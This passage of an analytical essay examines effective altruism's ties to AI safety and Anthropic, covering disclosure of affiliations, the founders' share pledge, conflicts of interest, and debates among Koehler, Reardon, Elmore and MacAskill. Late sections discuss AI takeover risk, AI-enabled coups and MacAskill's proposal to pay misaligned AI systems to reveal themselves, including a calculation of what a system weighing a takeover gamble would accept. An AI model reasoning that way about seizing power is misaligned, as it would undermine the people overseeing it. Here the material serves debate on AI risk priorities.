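- Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive, was one of the trustees with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board.

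The post suggested that Anthropic's leaders could say that EA's principles motivate many people at the company, without calling it an EA organisation. The author trusted them less after reading the interview and worried about how honest they would be when more was at stake.

To judge this complaint, it helps to separate three things that "keeping a distance" can mean.

| | Example | What an outsider can fairly object to |
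|---|---|---|
| Hiding a tie | Someone who knows EA well tells a journalist that they know little about it | The false impression |
| Not mentioning a tie | Organisers who met through EA advertise a course on AI safety, and explain their background if anyone asks | Usually nothing |
| Having no tie | The head of a health charity accepts a grant that GiveWell recommended, but has never taken part in EA | Nothing |

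It isn't always clear who belongs to the EA community. Another trustee ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported, and one forum user doubted that this made her part of it. Not mentioning a tie can also mislead people who are relying on someone's independence. A student who teaches a reading group usually has no duty to volunteer such ties, but an evaluator that inspects Anthropic should disclose its connections to the company's founders without being asked, because governments need that information to decide how far to trust the results.

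One commenter assessed each of Daniela Amodei's answers about EA separately. The commenter accepted that she does not identify with the term, which is hers to decide, but rejected her claim that she was no expert, given her marriage and her past. The commenter also could not see how she could call the movement outdated when two organisations her husband had helped to create were still among its most important. Saying she was "not the expert" could be ordinary modesty. But together, the answers leave readers believing that Anthropic has much less to do with EA than it does, so the criticism is mostly fair.

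Commenters also cited the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said that both were excited about effective altruism. Some thought it was unfair to use a wedding website against anyone. One person who had recruited for EA organisations wrote that several candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they did not want forum users discussing their private lives. Others replied that the public has a legitimate interest in the affiliations of people who run one of the most powerful AI companies.

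An Anthropic employee who identifies with EA partly defended those statements. The employee would not have made them and found them misleading on their own, but pointed out that a journalist can search years of public remarks for the most embarrassing ones. The employee wrote that EA influences Anthropic far more than almost any other large company, but far less than an actual EA organisation. The employee also noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with EA, which could give the company's leaders a reason other than embarrassment to avoid the EA label.

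Daniela Amodei gave a more careful answer in a later interview, comparing her position to that of someone who shares some of a political ideology's views without belonging to the party. Several forum users thought this was an improvement, while others attributed the change to the ridicule that followed the first interview. Scribner reported in September 2026 that neither Amodei had ever identified as an effective altruist.

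Some commenters saw EA's reputation as a shared resource that each person has a reason to neglect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation loses 5 units of goodwill by acknowledging its debt to EA, but improves EA's image enough to be worth 0.2 units to each of 100 similar organisations. If only one speaks up, it loses 5 units and the others gain 20 in total. If all 101 do, each gains 20 from the others and loses 5, so each is 15 units better off than if everyone had kept quiet. Yet each would be 5 units better off still if it kept quiet while the rest spoke up. The example assumes that speaking up improves EA's image, which may not be true when the speaker is an AI company that many people distrust.

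Matt Reardon thinks some people in AI safety have gone from not mentioning EA to disparaging it, and that this is a mistake even on their own terms. He does not expect everyone to advertise where their ideas came from, and he agrees that a niche label can make it needlessly hard to build alliances. But well-informed listeners know that certain concerns about AI, such as extinction, came to the field largely through EA. If an AI safety advocate calls EA foolish, these listeners may conclude that the concerns are foolish too. The argument is weaker for audiences who have never heard of EA, and it doesn't rule out honest criticism. Someone can say that EA was wrong to trust Bankman-Fried and still explain why its early work on AI was valuable.

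### Anthropic's shares and EA's independence

Money would still connect Anthropic to EA even if nobody at the company mentioned EA again. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge that Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price. A month earlier, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) had used the latest private price to value the same pledge at about $79 billion.

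The pledge by Anthropic's founders is worth roughly 56 times the amount that organisations connected with EA moved in 2025, which was about $2 billion. If the founders gave those organisations 1 per cent of the pledged amount each year, they would add $1.1 billion, more than half of the 2025 total. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are also becoming rich, and the company matches their gifts of shares.

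Nobody knows how much of this will go to EA's causes. Sataua notes that the company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the recipients undecided. Dario Amodei has explained his own pledge mainly as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, and at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Anthropic is also putting 5 per cent of its shares into a separate public benefit fund, which may support workers affected by AI. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

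Pollard reports that some observers expect charities linked to EA to gain the most. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new money for animal advocacy, and says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Relying on hundreds of donors with shares in Anthropic would be safer than relying on one Bankman-Fried, since they are unlikely to all change their minds at once. But they would all have less to give if Anthropic's share price fell.

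The money also creates a conflict of interest. A commenter on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* estimated in 2025 that people aligned with EA owned Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. A second commenter warned in reply that people in EA might go easy on Anthropic, be harder on OpenAI or favour policies that suit Anthropic, and that their grantees might hesitate to criticise the company even if no funder would mind. The second commenter compared this to asking EA for an opinion on cryptocurrency when Bankman-Fried was its donor, but thought the problem was worse with AI because judging AI companies is part of EA's work.

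The commenter added that a sensible official who knew about the shares would discount even honest advice on AI from EA unless EA could show that the money had not influenced it. This is very hard to show in a technical field that changes quickly, and competitors such as OpenAI have every reason to bring up the shares.

Giving the shares away solves only part of the problem. According to Pollard, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But if the non-profit supports their causes, those causes still have more to spend when Anthropic does well. Donating shares won't necessarily reduce the founders' control either. Sataua explains that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' joint majority of shareholder votes.

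The commenter suggested a firewall between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the people who decide on grants. It would matter most for organisations that evaluate AI companies or advise governments on regulating them. A charity that campaigns against caging hens can accept an Anthropic employee's donation with much less risk to its credibility, because nobody relies on it to assess Anthropic.

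## Whether AI safety still needs effective altruism

Shared donors will probably keep effective altruism (EA) and AI safety connected for years, but that doesn't give people in AI safety a reason to keep EA's ideas. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill wrote that he had met people who saw EA as "a legacy movement, set to wither and fade away" and were content with that. He often met this attitude among people heavily involved in AI safety, including at Constellation, an office many of them share.

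People who favor looser ties think EA did its job by drawing attention to AI early, and that talk of pledges and veganism may now put off the officials and engineers the field needs. A commenter on a 2026 essay by Reardon thought the case for EA was much weaker if everyone was confident about the best thing to do, because they should then just do it.

This reasoning assumes that the hard thinking ends once somebody has chosen AI.

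### Koehler's argument for keeping EA

The fullest reply comes from someone whose organisation has already put AI first. Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, argued that her web team at 80,000 Hours should keep teaching EA's ideas and encouraging readers to join the EA community. She wrote it as a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum. She also thought it useful to have people who might leave AI for a more pressing problem, but she left that benefit out of the argument, which has three premises:

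1. Nobody knows reliably what will make AI go well, so people working on it have to keep thinking for themselves and changing course.
2. Advanced AI will raise new moral questions with enormous stakes, in a field full of money, power and hype. This calls for a movement that reasons openly about right and wrong.
3. EA is openly moral and at least somewhat able to prepare people to make such decisions, and no existing alternative is clearly better.

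To support the first premise, Koehler compared the effort to a start-up that is still experimenting with products and needs people who can work out what to make, whereas a factory with a working design can simply hire more people. She partly accepted the objection that plans for AI safety are now taking shape, particularly for areas such as governing the supply of AI chips. But she said the worry that a small group might use AI to seize power had surfaced only recently, and that researchers were still working out what the problem was.

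This premise has some independent support. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they generally didn't think current work was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio favours neglected approaches, so the result supports its position, but people who work on alignment full-time have little reason to disparage their own field.

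The second premise is more controversial. Koehler's examples of new moral questions include whether AI systems should have rights and whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to AGI. An obvious objection is that what matters is doing good, and a movement can do that without talking about morality. Koehler replied by distinguishing two kinds of moral motivation. A nurse may care about particular good things, such as honesty and patients' health, without asking what makes them good. Someone else may want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call being moral *de dicto*. Koehler thought the nurse's kind of motivation works well in familiar situations, where long experience has shaped people's instincts. If AI transforms the world, he argued, people will have no such experience to rely on, and will have to work out what is right and do it for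 that reason.

Her reply is convincing about people who make large decisions, but much less so about everyone else. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model doesn't need an opinion on whether the model has rights. Open moral reasoning can also lead people badly astray. Koehler's examples of EA's moral innovations include earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate the money, and its most famous practitioner was Bankman-Fried. She acknowledged him as a mark against EA and admitted that people in EA get distracted by money and power too, but she thought a community that rewards people for doing the right thing makes them better able to resist those distractions.

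How far anyone needs such reasoning also depends on what "AI safety" covers. Koehler chose the phrase "making AI go well" because many people use "AI safety" to mean only technical work on keeping AI systems under control. That narrower work raises fewer moral questions, so the claim that it can do without EA is more plausible. One commenter on the memo at the forum thought even this would be true only briefly, arguing that people once had to be unusual to see that AI mattered at all, and that soon they will have to decide what kind of future to create.

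For the third premise, Koehler compared EA with three other groups, including the School of Moral Ambition, a young organisation that shares EA's openly moral approach. She warned that she didn't know these groups well.

| | Prepares people to rethink | Openly moral | Produces new moral ideas | Focused on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA | Yes, at least somewhat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rationalist community | Yes | Less so, as its main aim is better reasoning | Yes | Yes |
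| AI safety outside EA and rationalism | Doubtful | Doubtful | Mostly not | Yes |
| School of Moral Ambition | Plausibly | Yes | Probably not yet | No |

None of the four has everything she wanted. She saw a case for a new movement dedicated to making AGI go well, but expected that starting one would be slow and probably fail. She also thought it reasonable to try to give the existing AI safety community more of EA's qualities. If that worked, the field could keep what she values in EA without needing EA itself. Her argument therefore supports certain habits of mind more strongly than it supports EA. It supports EA mainly if another community has too little time to learn those habits.

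### How a means can replace the end

Koehler worried about people who have never learned to think about what is good, while Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, worried about people who learn to and then stop. He had already criticised people in AI safety for disparaging EA. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Reardon (2025) argued that organisations founded by people in EA were playing down existential risk to attract talent and political allies, planning to use their influence against that risk later. He compared them to a young idealist who enters politics, keeps compromising to stay in office, and eventually votes for things they once opposed.

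Reardon began by describing a retreat, which he said was fictionalised. About 25 people attended, from a local EA group that had adopted a neutral name. He guessed that only three or four were vegetarian or vegan, whereas before 2023 he would have expected about 70 per cent. A short talk on earning to give drew beginners' questions, such as whether governments should be doing this instead, and a few people took mild offence. Almost all the rest of the programme was about AI.

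The scene explains Reardon's worry but is weak evidence for it, since readers can't tell which details he invented. A group that had succeeded in attracting people from outside EA would probably also have few vegetarians. One reader objected to treating veganism as a moral standard, arguing that it is among the least cost-effective ways to help. Reardon's better reason for bringing up animals was that anyone who claims to be working on the most important problem should regularly compare it with something as terrible and certain as factory farming. To make the comparison, they have to explain exactly how their project reduces existential risk, which people who eat meat can do too.

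Reardon's other example, a real one, was BlueDot Impact's AI safety course. Its introductory reading on AI's risks covered discrimination, copyright, the exploitation of workers, privacy, loneliness and faulty self-driving cars before what he called "real risks". He had several times met people with impressive CVs who had finished the course and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. He wrote that he singled out BlueDot because its materials were public, and that he had seen worse courses elsewhere.

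He didn't say how many graduates he had met, so we can't know how typical they were. But if a course leaves even some graduates unaware of the risk it exists to reduce, it has a more serious problem than a gentle first week. The caution may also be unnecessary, since ControlAI won the support of more than a hundred British lawmakers while talking openly about extinction.

In a reply to the essay, Aldred described three ways in which seeking influence can displace the goal it was meant to serve:

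- **Waiting too long.** An organisation still cares about existential risk, but it can always gain a little more influence first. By the time it decides to act, the chance has gone.
- **Gradual change of values.** Someone who spends years among policy officials may come to believe that unemployment matters as much as extinction. In an organisation, hires from outside shift the culture slightly, the staff most worried about existential risk leave, and their departure shifts it further.
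- **Following status.** Within EA, people gain respect by working to reduce existential risk. Elsewhere they gain it by building better products or taking up a fashionable issue, so someone who moves into wider circles may change direction without noticing.

Aldred speculated that the last was the most common. Reardon thought all three were happening and making one another worse. Each needs a different remedy. A deadline for using influence would help an organisation that keeps waiting, but not one whose staff no longer want what its founders wanted. Aldred didn't think organisations should respond by staying small and avoiding the wider world.

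Reardon accepted that some compromises were worth making and wrote that matters had not reached a crisis. In his 2026 essay, he called the attempt to build a professional AI safety field without EA's ideology an "emphatically worthwhile experiment". He argued that it went wrong because FTX collapsed while it was under way and almost everyone fled into the professional field. He wanted more people to learn the whole picture from the beginning, including why anyone came to worry about AI. The most impressive people he knew had started by wanting to do good and had built their own view of the world, and they still trusted their methods of reasoning more than their conclusions.

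One commenter doubted that this could last, arguing that a movement can't be stable if its members trust its tools more than its conclusions but also treat AI safety as settled. Doctors can do something similar when they prescribe a drug confidently and still read the new trials. But a hospital doesn't depend on that one drug for its income, whereas many organisations would have to close if their staff decided that AI safety was the wrong priority.

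Reardon also conceded that questions about priorities and personal morality may not be very impactful when AI is so urgent, and that his own project was "maximizing EA ideas" rather than impact. Someone who cares only about reducing the danger from AI could accept everything he says about EA's value and still spend the money elsewhere.

### Does EA make AI safety work better?

If Koehler is right, people shaped by EA should do better work on AI than similar people who were not. Caleb Parikh, a commenter on her memo, thought almost all the people making the best contributions had values typical of EA, and named 13 people with at least some connection to the movement, including Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Parikh conceded that some of them wouldn't call themselves effective altruists, that knowing so many people in EA had probably biased the list,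 and that EA may no longer be able to attract such people.

A user called titotal replied that the people shaping AGI are those building it, and that the most influential of them, Sam Altman, had publicly split with EA. Parikh had meant people who make a positive difference, so the two were partly talking about different groups. Another user, David T, argued that the answer depends on what counts as the best work. If it means research on preventing catastrophe at a few small institutes, most of the researchers will naturally be close to EA, because EA organisations have spent years steering people there. Under a broader definition that includes research on cultural bias or jobs, few of the leading people would have any connection to EA.

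A list of names can't settle this, because EA's share of the best researchers has to be compared with its share of the whole field. Suppose that 80 of a field's 100 researchers came through EA, and that they are as good as the other 20. About eight of the ten best researchers will then be from EA, even though EA made nobody better. Eli Rose, who funded work on both EA and AI safety at Open Philanthropy, made a per-person comparison under the memo, writing that people from EA were still outperforming others "person-for-person", for example in founding research agendas, but he gave no figures.

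In the 2023 survey of AI safety experts, Justen and colleagues came closer to the right question by asking whether, among equally talented people, engaging with EA generally makes their AI safety work better or worse. Their examples of engagement were attending EA Global and being active in a student group. The 14 answers averaged 4.9, apparently on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. Respondents credited EA with good reasoning, sensible priorities and taking risks seriously. They also thought it could do harm by making people look like cult members or by directing promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work.

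The answers had a standard deviation of 1.0. If the 14 experts were a random sample, the true average would probably be between about 4.3 and 5.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the favourable result. But CEA staff chose whom to ask, and pointed out that they were less likely to know experts who think EA makes the work worse. So although the result is good evidence that people CEA knows value EA's influence, it is poor evidence about the field as a whole.

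People also disagree about what EA contributes. One commenter on the memo suggested that EA finds people who already like its way of thinking, puts them in touch, and lets newcomers pick up the ideas from the network. The commenter thought teaching the concepts achieved little by itself, except with people already halfway to being effective altruists. Koehler saw more value in spreading the ideas. Even if EA works mainly as a filter, AI safety would lose something without it. Noah Birnbaum, the organiser at the University of Chicago, argued that people may join AI safety for prestige or future power without realising it, and that years spent in EA beforehand are evidence of better motives. That evidence gets weaker as EA becomes a route to well-paid jobs in AI.

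It is clearer how much the two groups already differ. AE Studio surveyed both the alignment researchers and about 250 people who were active in EA but not in technical alignment.

| | People in EA | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Politically progressive | about 80% | about 55% |
| Men for each woman | about 2 | almost 9 |
| Involved for at least two years | about 65% | about 40% |
| Importance of compassion in moral views | Higher | High, but lower than in EA |
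| Importance of individual liberty | Lower | Higher |

The EA members surveyed generally saw AI as promising, but less so than global health and animal welfare. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be EA's main focus. This partly reflects AE Studio's sample, which left out the members most committed to AI. AE Studio also recruited both the EA members and the AI safety researchers through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, so the researchers it surveyed probably had closer ties to EA than the field as a whole.

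Given these differences, a field of only alignment researchers would have a narrower range of moral and political views than the two groups together, though the differences don't show which group does better work. More than 55 per cent of the researchers wanted alignment to draw on more disciplines. In their written answers, researchers described their community as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few people. EA has attracted the same criticisms, so closer ties to it would be unlikely to fix these problems.

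### "A talent program for Anthropic"

The sharpest objection to Koehler's memo came from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She wrote that EA's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic", and that "make AI go well" was code for the company's agenda. Koehler had praised EA because its methods and projects are always open to renegotiation, but Elmore replied that support for Anthropic was not. Like Geoffrey Miller, she blamed 80,000 Hours for steering people into AI companies. She complained that people in EA sneered at a book that could have rallied the public, and that young members were afraid to agree with it for fear of seeming unsophisticated. She thought more recruitment would not teach anyone to think flexibly until EA changed.

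If she is right, Koehler's third premise fails. A community can't claim to prepare people for hard decisions if its members feel unable to question the most important one, which is whether to help build the technology.

Ben West agreed that people in EA too often preferred the pay, status and comfort of AI companies to projects that would do more good. But in West's experience, people from EA also did most of the unglamorous work. They seemed to make up less than a quarter of the teams that deal with misuse of the leading companies' products, but more than 80 per cent of the people on the scrappiest safety projects West had worked on. These are one person's impressions, and they don't quite answer Elmore's point. People from EA could dominate the small projects even if most of them worked for companies, since a fifth of a 100-person company team is 20 people, while four fifths of a five-person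 project is only four. Elmore replied that her concern was this pull towards the companies and its effect on EA's culture.

David Manheim, who had long argued that EA should not be a single close community, thought friendship was part of the problem because people find it harder to oppose AI companies when they belong to the same community as the companies' staff.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI development deliberately. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, so working inside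 a company doesn't necessarily stop people from saying in public that the technology may need to slow down.

But the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down at that time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, only the option of slowing down later. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, was harsher and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). There is no count of how many signatories came through EA, so the letter isn't evidence that EA's influence made company staff either bolder or more timid.

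Amodei's own position also changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, he wrote that the events of the previous few months had convinced him that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Elmore was therefore wrong if she meant that nothing in Anthropic's agenda could change. But Amodei still rejected a pause, the point she cares about most, as "both infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that the company's theory of how it does good had not changed.

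By that theory, supplying Anthropic with talent is useful. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Elmore could reply that, as Amodei admits, being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

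Critics thought the new limits were far too small. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wanted the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the proposals a step in the right direction, but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

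Häggström supposed, for the sake of argument, that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The voluntary waits would then total 84 days, and the waits in the proposed law 12 to 18 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The waits may also delay progress by less than these totals, because researchers can keep working with older models during them.

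The charge that people in EA shun public campaigning is weaker than it was when Elmore made it. In 2026, 80,000 Hours, the organisation she blamed most, began suggesting ways for the general public to put pressure on governments. Slowing down also had support among insiders, with more than 60 per cent of alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey backing a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development. Manheim's point about friendship suggests that many of those researchers may have kept quiet at work, but the survey didn't include a question about this.

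Elmore's objection is therefore strongest against the career advice people receive after an EA course. Koehler wants EA to produce people who can change direction when the evidence changes. To achieve that, organisers and advisers would have to present the case for staying out of AI companies as seriously as the case for joining them, and tell students which of their advisers work for such companies.

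## MacAskill's third way: causes beyond AI safety

Koehler expected advanced AI to raise new moral questions, and MacAskill wants effective altruism to make them a large part of its work. He proposed this in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025) as an alternative to two attitudes he kept encountering. The first, common in AI safety, was that EA is a legacy movement, and the second was that it should return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

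CEA grew in 2025 and held its biggest EA Global so far, which makes it hard to say that EA is fading. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that new Giving What We Can pledges had dropped from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023, but were growing again by 20 to 30 per cent a year. People who call EA a legacy can accept all this, because they say they no longer need its help in choosing what to work on. Zabel thought most of EA's leading thinkers still held its values but no longer believed that working on EA itself was the way to pursue them.

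MacAskill isn't attached to the name either. He pointed out that nobody calls themselves a suffragette for believing that women should vote, and said the best outcome would be for the term "EA" to become just as quaint. He disagrees with the legacy view about whether EA's way of thinking is still needed.

### What EA would take on

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill complained that companies were racing to build AGI with no picture of a good society in which people live beside trillions of AI beings. He admitted that he had no clue what it would look like. His list of causes keeps global health, factory farming, AI safety and biosecurity, and adds others, including:

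- **AI character:** how AI systems should behave, and how far they should simply obey.
- **AI welfare and rights:** whether AI systems can be harmed, and what people would owe them.
- **AI-enabled coups:** a small group using AI to seize power without the soldiers and officials it would once have needed.
- **Persuasion and reasoning:** AI that manipulates public debate, or helps people think and cooperate better.
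- **Gradual disempowerment:** people losing influence step by step as AI takes over economic and political roles, without any sudden takeover.
- **Space governance:** who may claim and use resources beyond Earth.

MacAskill describes a range of possible AI characters. At one end is an AI that, like a hammer, does whatever its owner wants, harmful or not. At the other is an AI with its own goals that helps only when it wants to or is paid. He would like something in between, with a general concern for others but no particular moral doctrine to promote. A few companies currently choose AI's character. Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill in 2026, said it would become the personality of most of the world's workforce.

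Some of the new work overlaps with AI safety. MacAskill suggests paying AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned. Suppose that such a system has a 50 per cent chance of taking over a world economy worth $1 quadrillion. If it values every dollar equally, it will refuse any offer below $500 trillion. He therefore wants companies to train AI systems to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest certainty to a gamble. With invented figures, a system that valued money logarithmically and would still have $1 million after a failed takeover should accept any total above

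$$\sqrt{10^{6} \times 10^{15}} \approx \$32\text{ billion}$$

MacAskill acknowledges that people have no established way to make binding contracts with an AI, and that an AI would struggle to tell a real offer from a test.

He gave rough targets for how much of EA the wider agenda should occupy.

| Part of EA | Proposed share | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 30% or more | Causes beyond AI safety, biosecurity, animals and global health |
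| Online debate | About 50% | The transition to a society with AGI |
| People's main work | About 15%, rising to 30% or more | Causes outside the classic list |
| People who might switch in a few years | 50% or more | The same causes |

It isn't clear whether ordinary AI safety counts towards the half of online debate. If it doesn't, AI in all its forms could easily take up more than the 50 to 60 per cent of discussion at which Zach Groff said he would start to worry. Groff liked many of the new causes but thought a wide range of subjects best showed what EA's principles could do.

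### How MacAskill's view has moved

In 2023 MacAskill wanted a separate AI safety movement. Two years later that movement existed, and he wanted EA to devote much of its own attention to the consequences of AGI. Both proposals would keep EA from becoming a recruiting arm for AI safety. He said he planned to keep his own focus for five years and then reassess it. A global health worker who felt crowded out in 2023 would still gain little, since the new causes would compete with global health for attention.

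MacAskill supports CEA's principles-first policy but worries that it can become cover for the "same old cause-areas we always had". He argues that if the principles mean following the evidence, a dramatic change in the world should lead to a different list of causes. He thinks people mistakenly treat AI as a single cause, when it is a set of predictions that affect almost every cause. Someone in global development, for example, could work on how poor countries might share in the wealth that AI creates.

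One commenter asked for a prominent example of the policy serving as cover. MacAskill's essay gives none, and he presents the charge as an impression from conversations and online discussion. The charge is still a useful warning, because an organisation can say it is open to every cause without adding one.

### His reasons for choosing these causes

MacAskill believes that the problems of AGI outside technical alignment and biosecurity are together at least as important as those two. Far fewer people work on them. AI safety has training programmes such as MATS, and some employers offer new technical researchers around $1 million a year including shares, while many of the other areas have almost no way for newcomers to enter. He also thinks these areas need people who will consider very strange ideas without becoming attached to them, a quality he regards as one of EA's strengths.

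His other main reason is that EA has become "intellectually adrift". He found the EA Forum underwhelming and thought much of the best discussion now took place in private documents. A dull forum can drive away good writers, which makes it duller still. LessWrong had declined in a similar way and recovered after a relaunch, so he thought new hard questions might revive EA too.

Several readers disagreed with this diagnosis. Groff thought EA bored people who had been around for years but still impressed newcomers. An academic who writes under the name lilly said that serious work had moved to magazines and journals, where editors improve it and more people see it. David Moss of Rethink Priorities thought part of the problem was that EA now did little research comparing causes. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute had closed, though Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works,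 had recently started.

A commenter called cb objected that people should choose causes by asking what would do the most good, and that asking how to rescue EA invites them to find whatever answer keeps the movement going. That is a fair criticism of the second reason but not of the first, because AI-enabled coups would be just as dangerous if the Forum were thriving.

### Growth, culture and a simple model

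MacAskill also thought EA was paying too much attention to growth and too little to what he called cultivation, which means getting better at turning money and work into good. A footnote to his essay sketches a model of this:

$$V = A \times F(K, L)$$

*V* is the good EA does, *K* its money, *L* its labour, and *A* the quality of its culture, institutions and knowledge. *F* has decreasing returns to scale, since people take the best opportunities first. If returns to scale are 0.8, doubling both money and labour multiplies *F* by

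$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

A given improvement in *A* is then worth 1.74 times as much as before, while an extra unit of money and labour together is worth only about 0.87 (2<sup>−0.2</sup>) times as much. Better culture has therefore become twice as valuable relative to further growth (1.74 ÷ 0.87).

MacAskill expects money to be a poor substitute for people. Economists usually express this with a constant-elasticity function:

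$$F(K,L) = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{\upsilon/\rho}$$

Here *α* sets the weight on money, a negative *ρ* makes money and labour hard to substitute for each other, and *υ* sets the returns to scale. The table uses invented values (*α* = 0.4, *ρ* = −1, *υ* = 0.8) and starts with one unit of each input.

| Money | Labour | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.74 |
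| 2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.50 |

If the number of people stays the same, even unlimited money raises output by only half. This limit matters because Anthropic's shares could bring EA money much faster than it can train people. MacAskill expects the limit to loosen as AI can do more of the work, because money will then buy labour directly.

The argument for cultivation assumes that improving *A* takes the same effort however large EA is. If changing the habits of twice as many people takes twice the effort, cultivation loses its advantage. The model also treats *A* as independent of growth, although rapid recruitment could dilute a culture. MacAskill, who stressed that he is not an economist, wanted a better version in which people could spend some of their labour on raising *A*. Even that version could not show which changes would raise it, so a critic could accept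 every equation and still believe that EA would improve most by talking less about AI.

### Can the new fields use more people?

MacAskill's biggest reservation was that these fields have few organisations, jobs or fellowships. He expected a period in which many people discuss the problems, a few build the institutions and most work elsewhere until there is something to join. He compared this to work on AI takeover in about 2014.

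cb thought the shortage of mentors and feedback made the new fields risky as well as small, because a few early contributors could set them on a bad course. The people wise enough to avoid this would also be valuable in AI safety, so moving them has a real cost. cb suspected, too, that people in EA overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. In practice cb's advice was close to MacAskill's, which was to keep these areas in mind for a move in three or four years.

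In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), one contributor recalled that work on AI takeover had once seemed just as speculative, with almost nowhere to work except MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The contributor had doubted that anyone could make progress and had been wrong. But this is a single example, and people remember it because it succeeded. It shows that a tiny field can grow, but not how often that happens, so it is a stronger argument for research and pilot projects than for sending many graduates into fields with no jobs.

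### If AI takeover comes first

MacAskill conceded that his argument might look very weak to someone who thinks AI will probably take over. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, thought this conceded too much. If there is a 90 per cent chance of takeover, and a 90 per cent chance that people waste most of the future's value even if they avoid it, the chance of a near-best future is 1 per cent. Eliminating either danger raises that chance to 10 per cent, but halving both raises it to about 30 per cent (0.55 × 0.55).

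MacAskill replied with a case in which AI safety does better. A third row uses invented numbers to show where the conclusion changes. Ord's row gives the chance of a near-best future, and the other two rows give the expected share of the best possible value.

| Assumptions | Now | No takeover risk | Both problems halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: 90% takeover risk, then 90% risk of waste | 1% | 10% | 30% |
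| MacAskill: 90% takeover risk, then 50% of value lost | 5% | 50% | 41% |
| Invented: 90% takeover risk, then 10% of value lost | 9% | 90% | 52% |

MacAskill still favoured a mixture in his own example, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one. But in the last row, halving the takeover risk alone gives almost 50 per cent, and halving the other problem adds less than three percentage points.

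RobertM of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, holds a view close to the one in that row. He expects superintelligence to take control out of human hands, for good or ill, and thinks a middling outcome unlikely. Work on democracy or AI character would then matter mainly if it helped to produce a friendly superintelligence. Caleb Parikh answered that coups and persuasion could determine how well people handle the transition, before anyone loses control. A high estimate of takeover risk therefore defeats MacAskill's proposal only if it is combined with the belief that, without a takeover, things will mostly go well or be beyond anyone's influence.

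### Could the new causes get in the way of a pause?

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, doubted that people could solve some of these problems without pausing AI for a long time, perhaps decades. Protecting AI welfare, for example, may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for centuries. He feared that a new field would fill with people whose income and status depended on having solutions, and that they would be reluctant to admit that the world needed a pause.

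MacAskill favoured slowing down, including a pause when AI reaches human level, but thought short delays would bring most of the benefit. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, extending that time from six months to a year is worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

Wei Dai replied that this can fail when people have to solve several problems to get a good outcome. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years is

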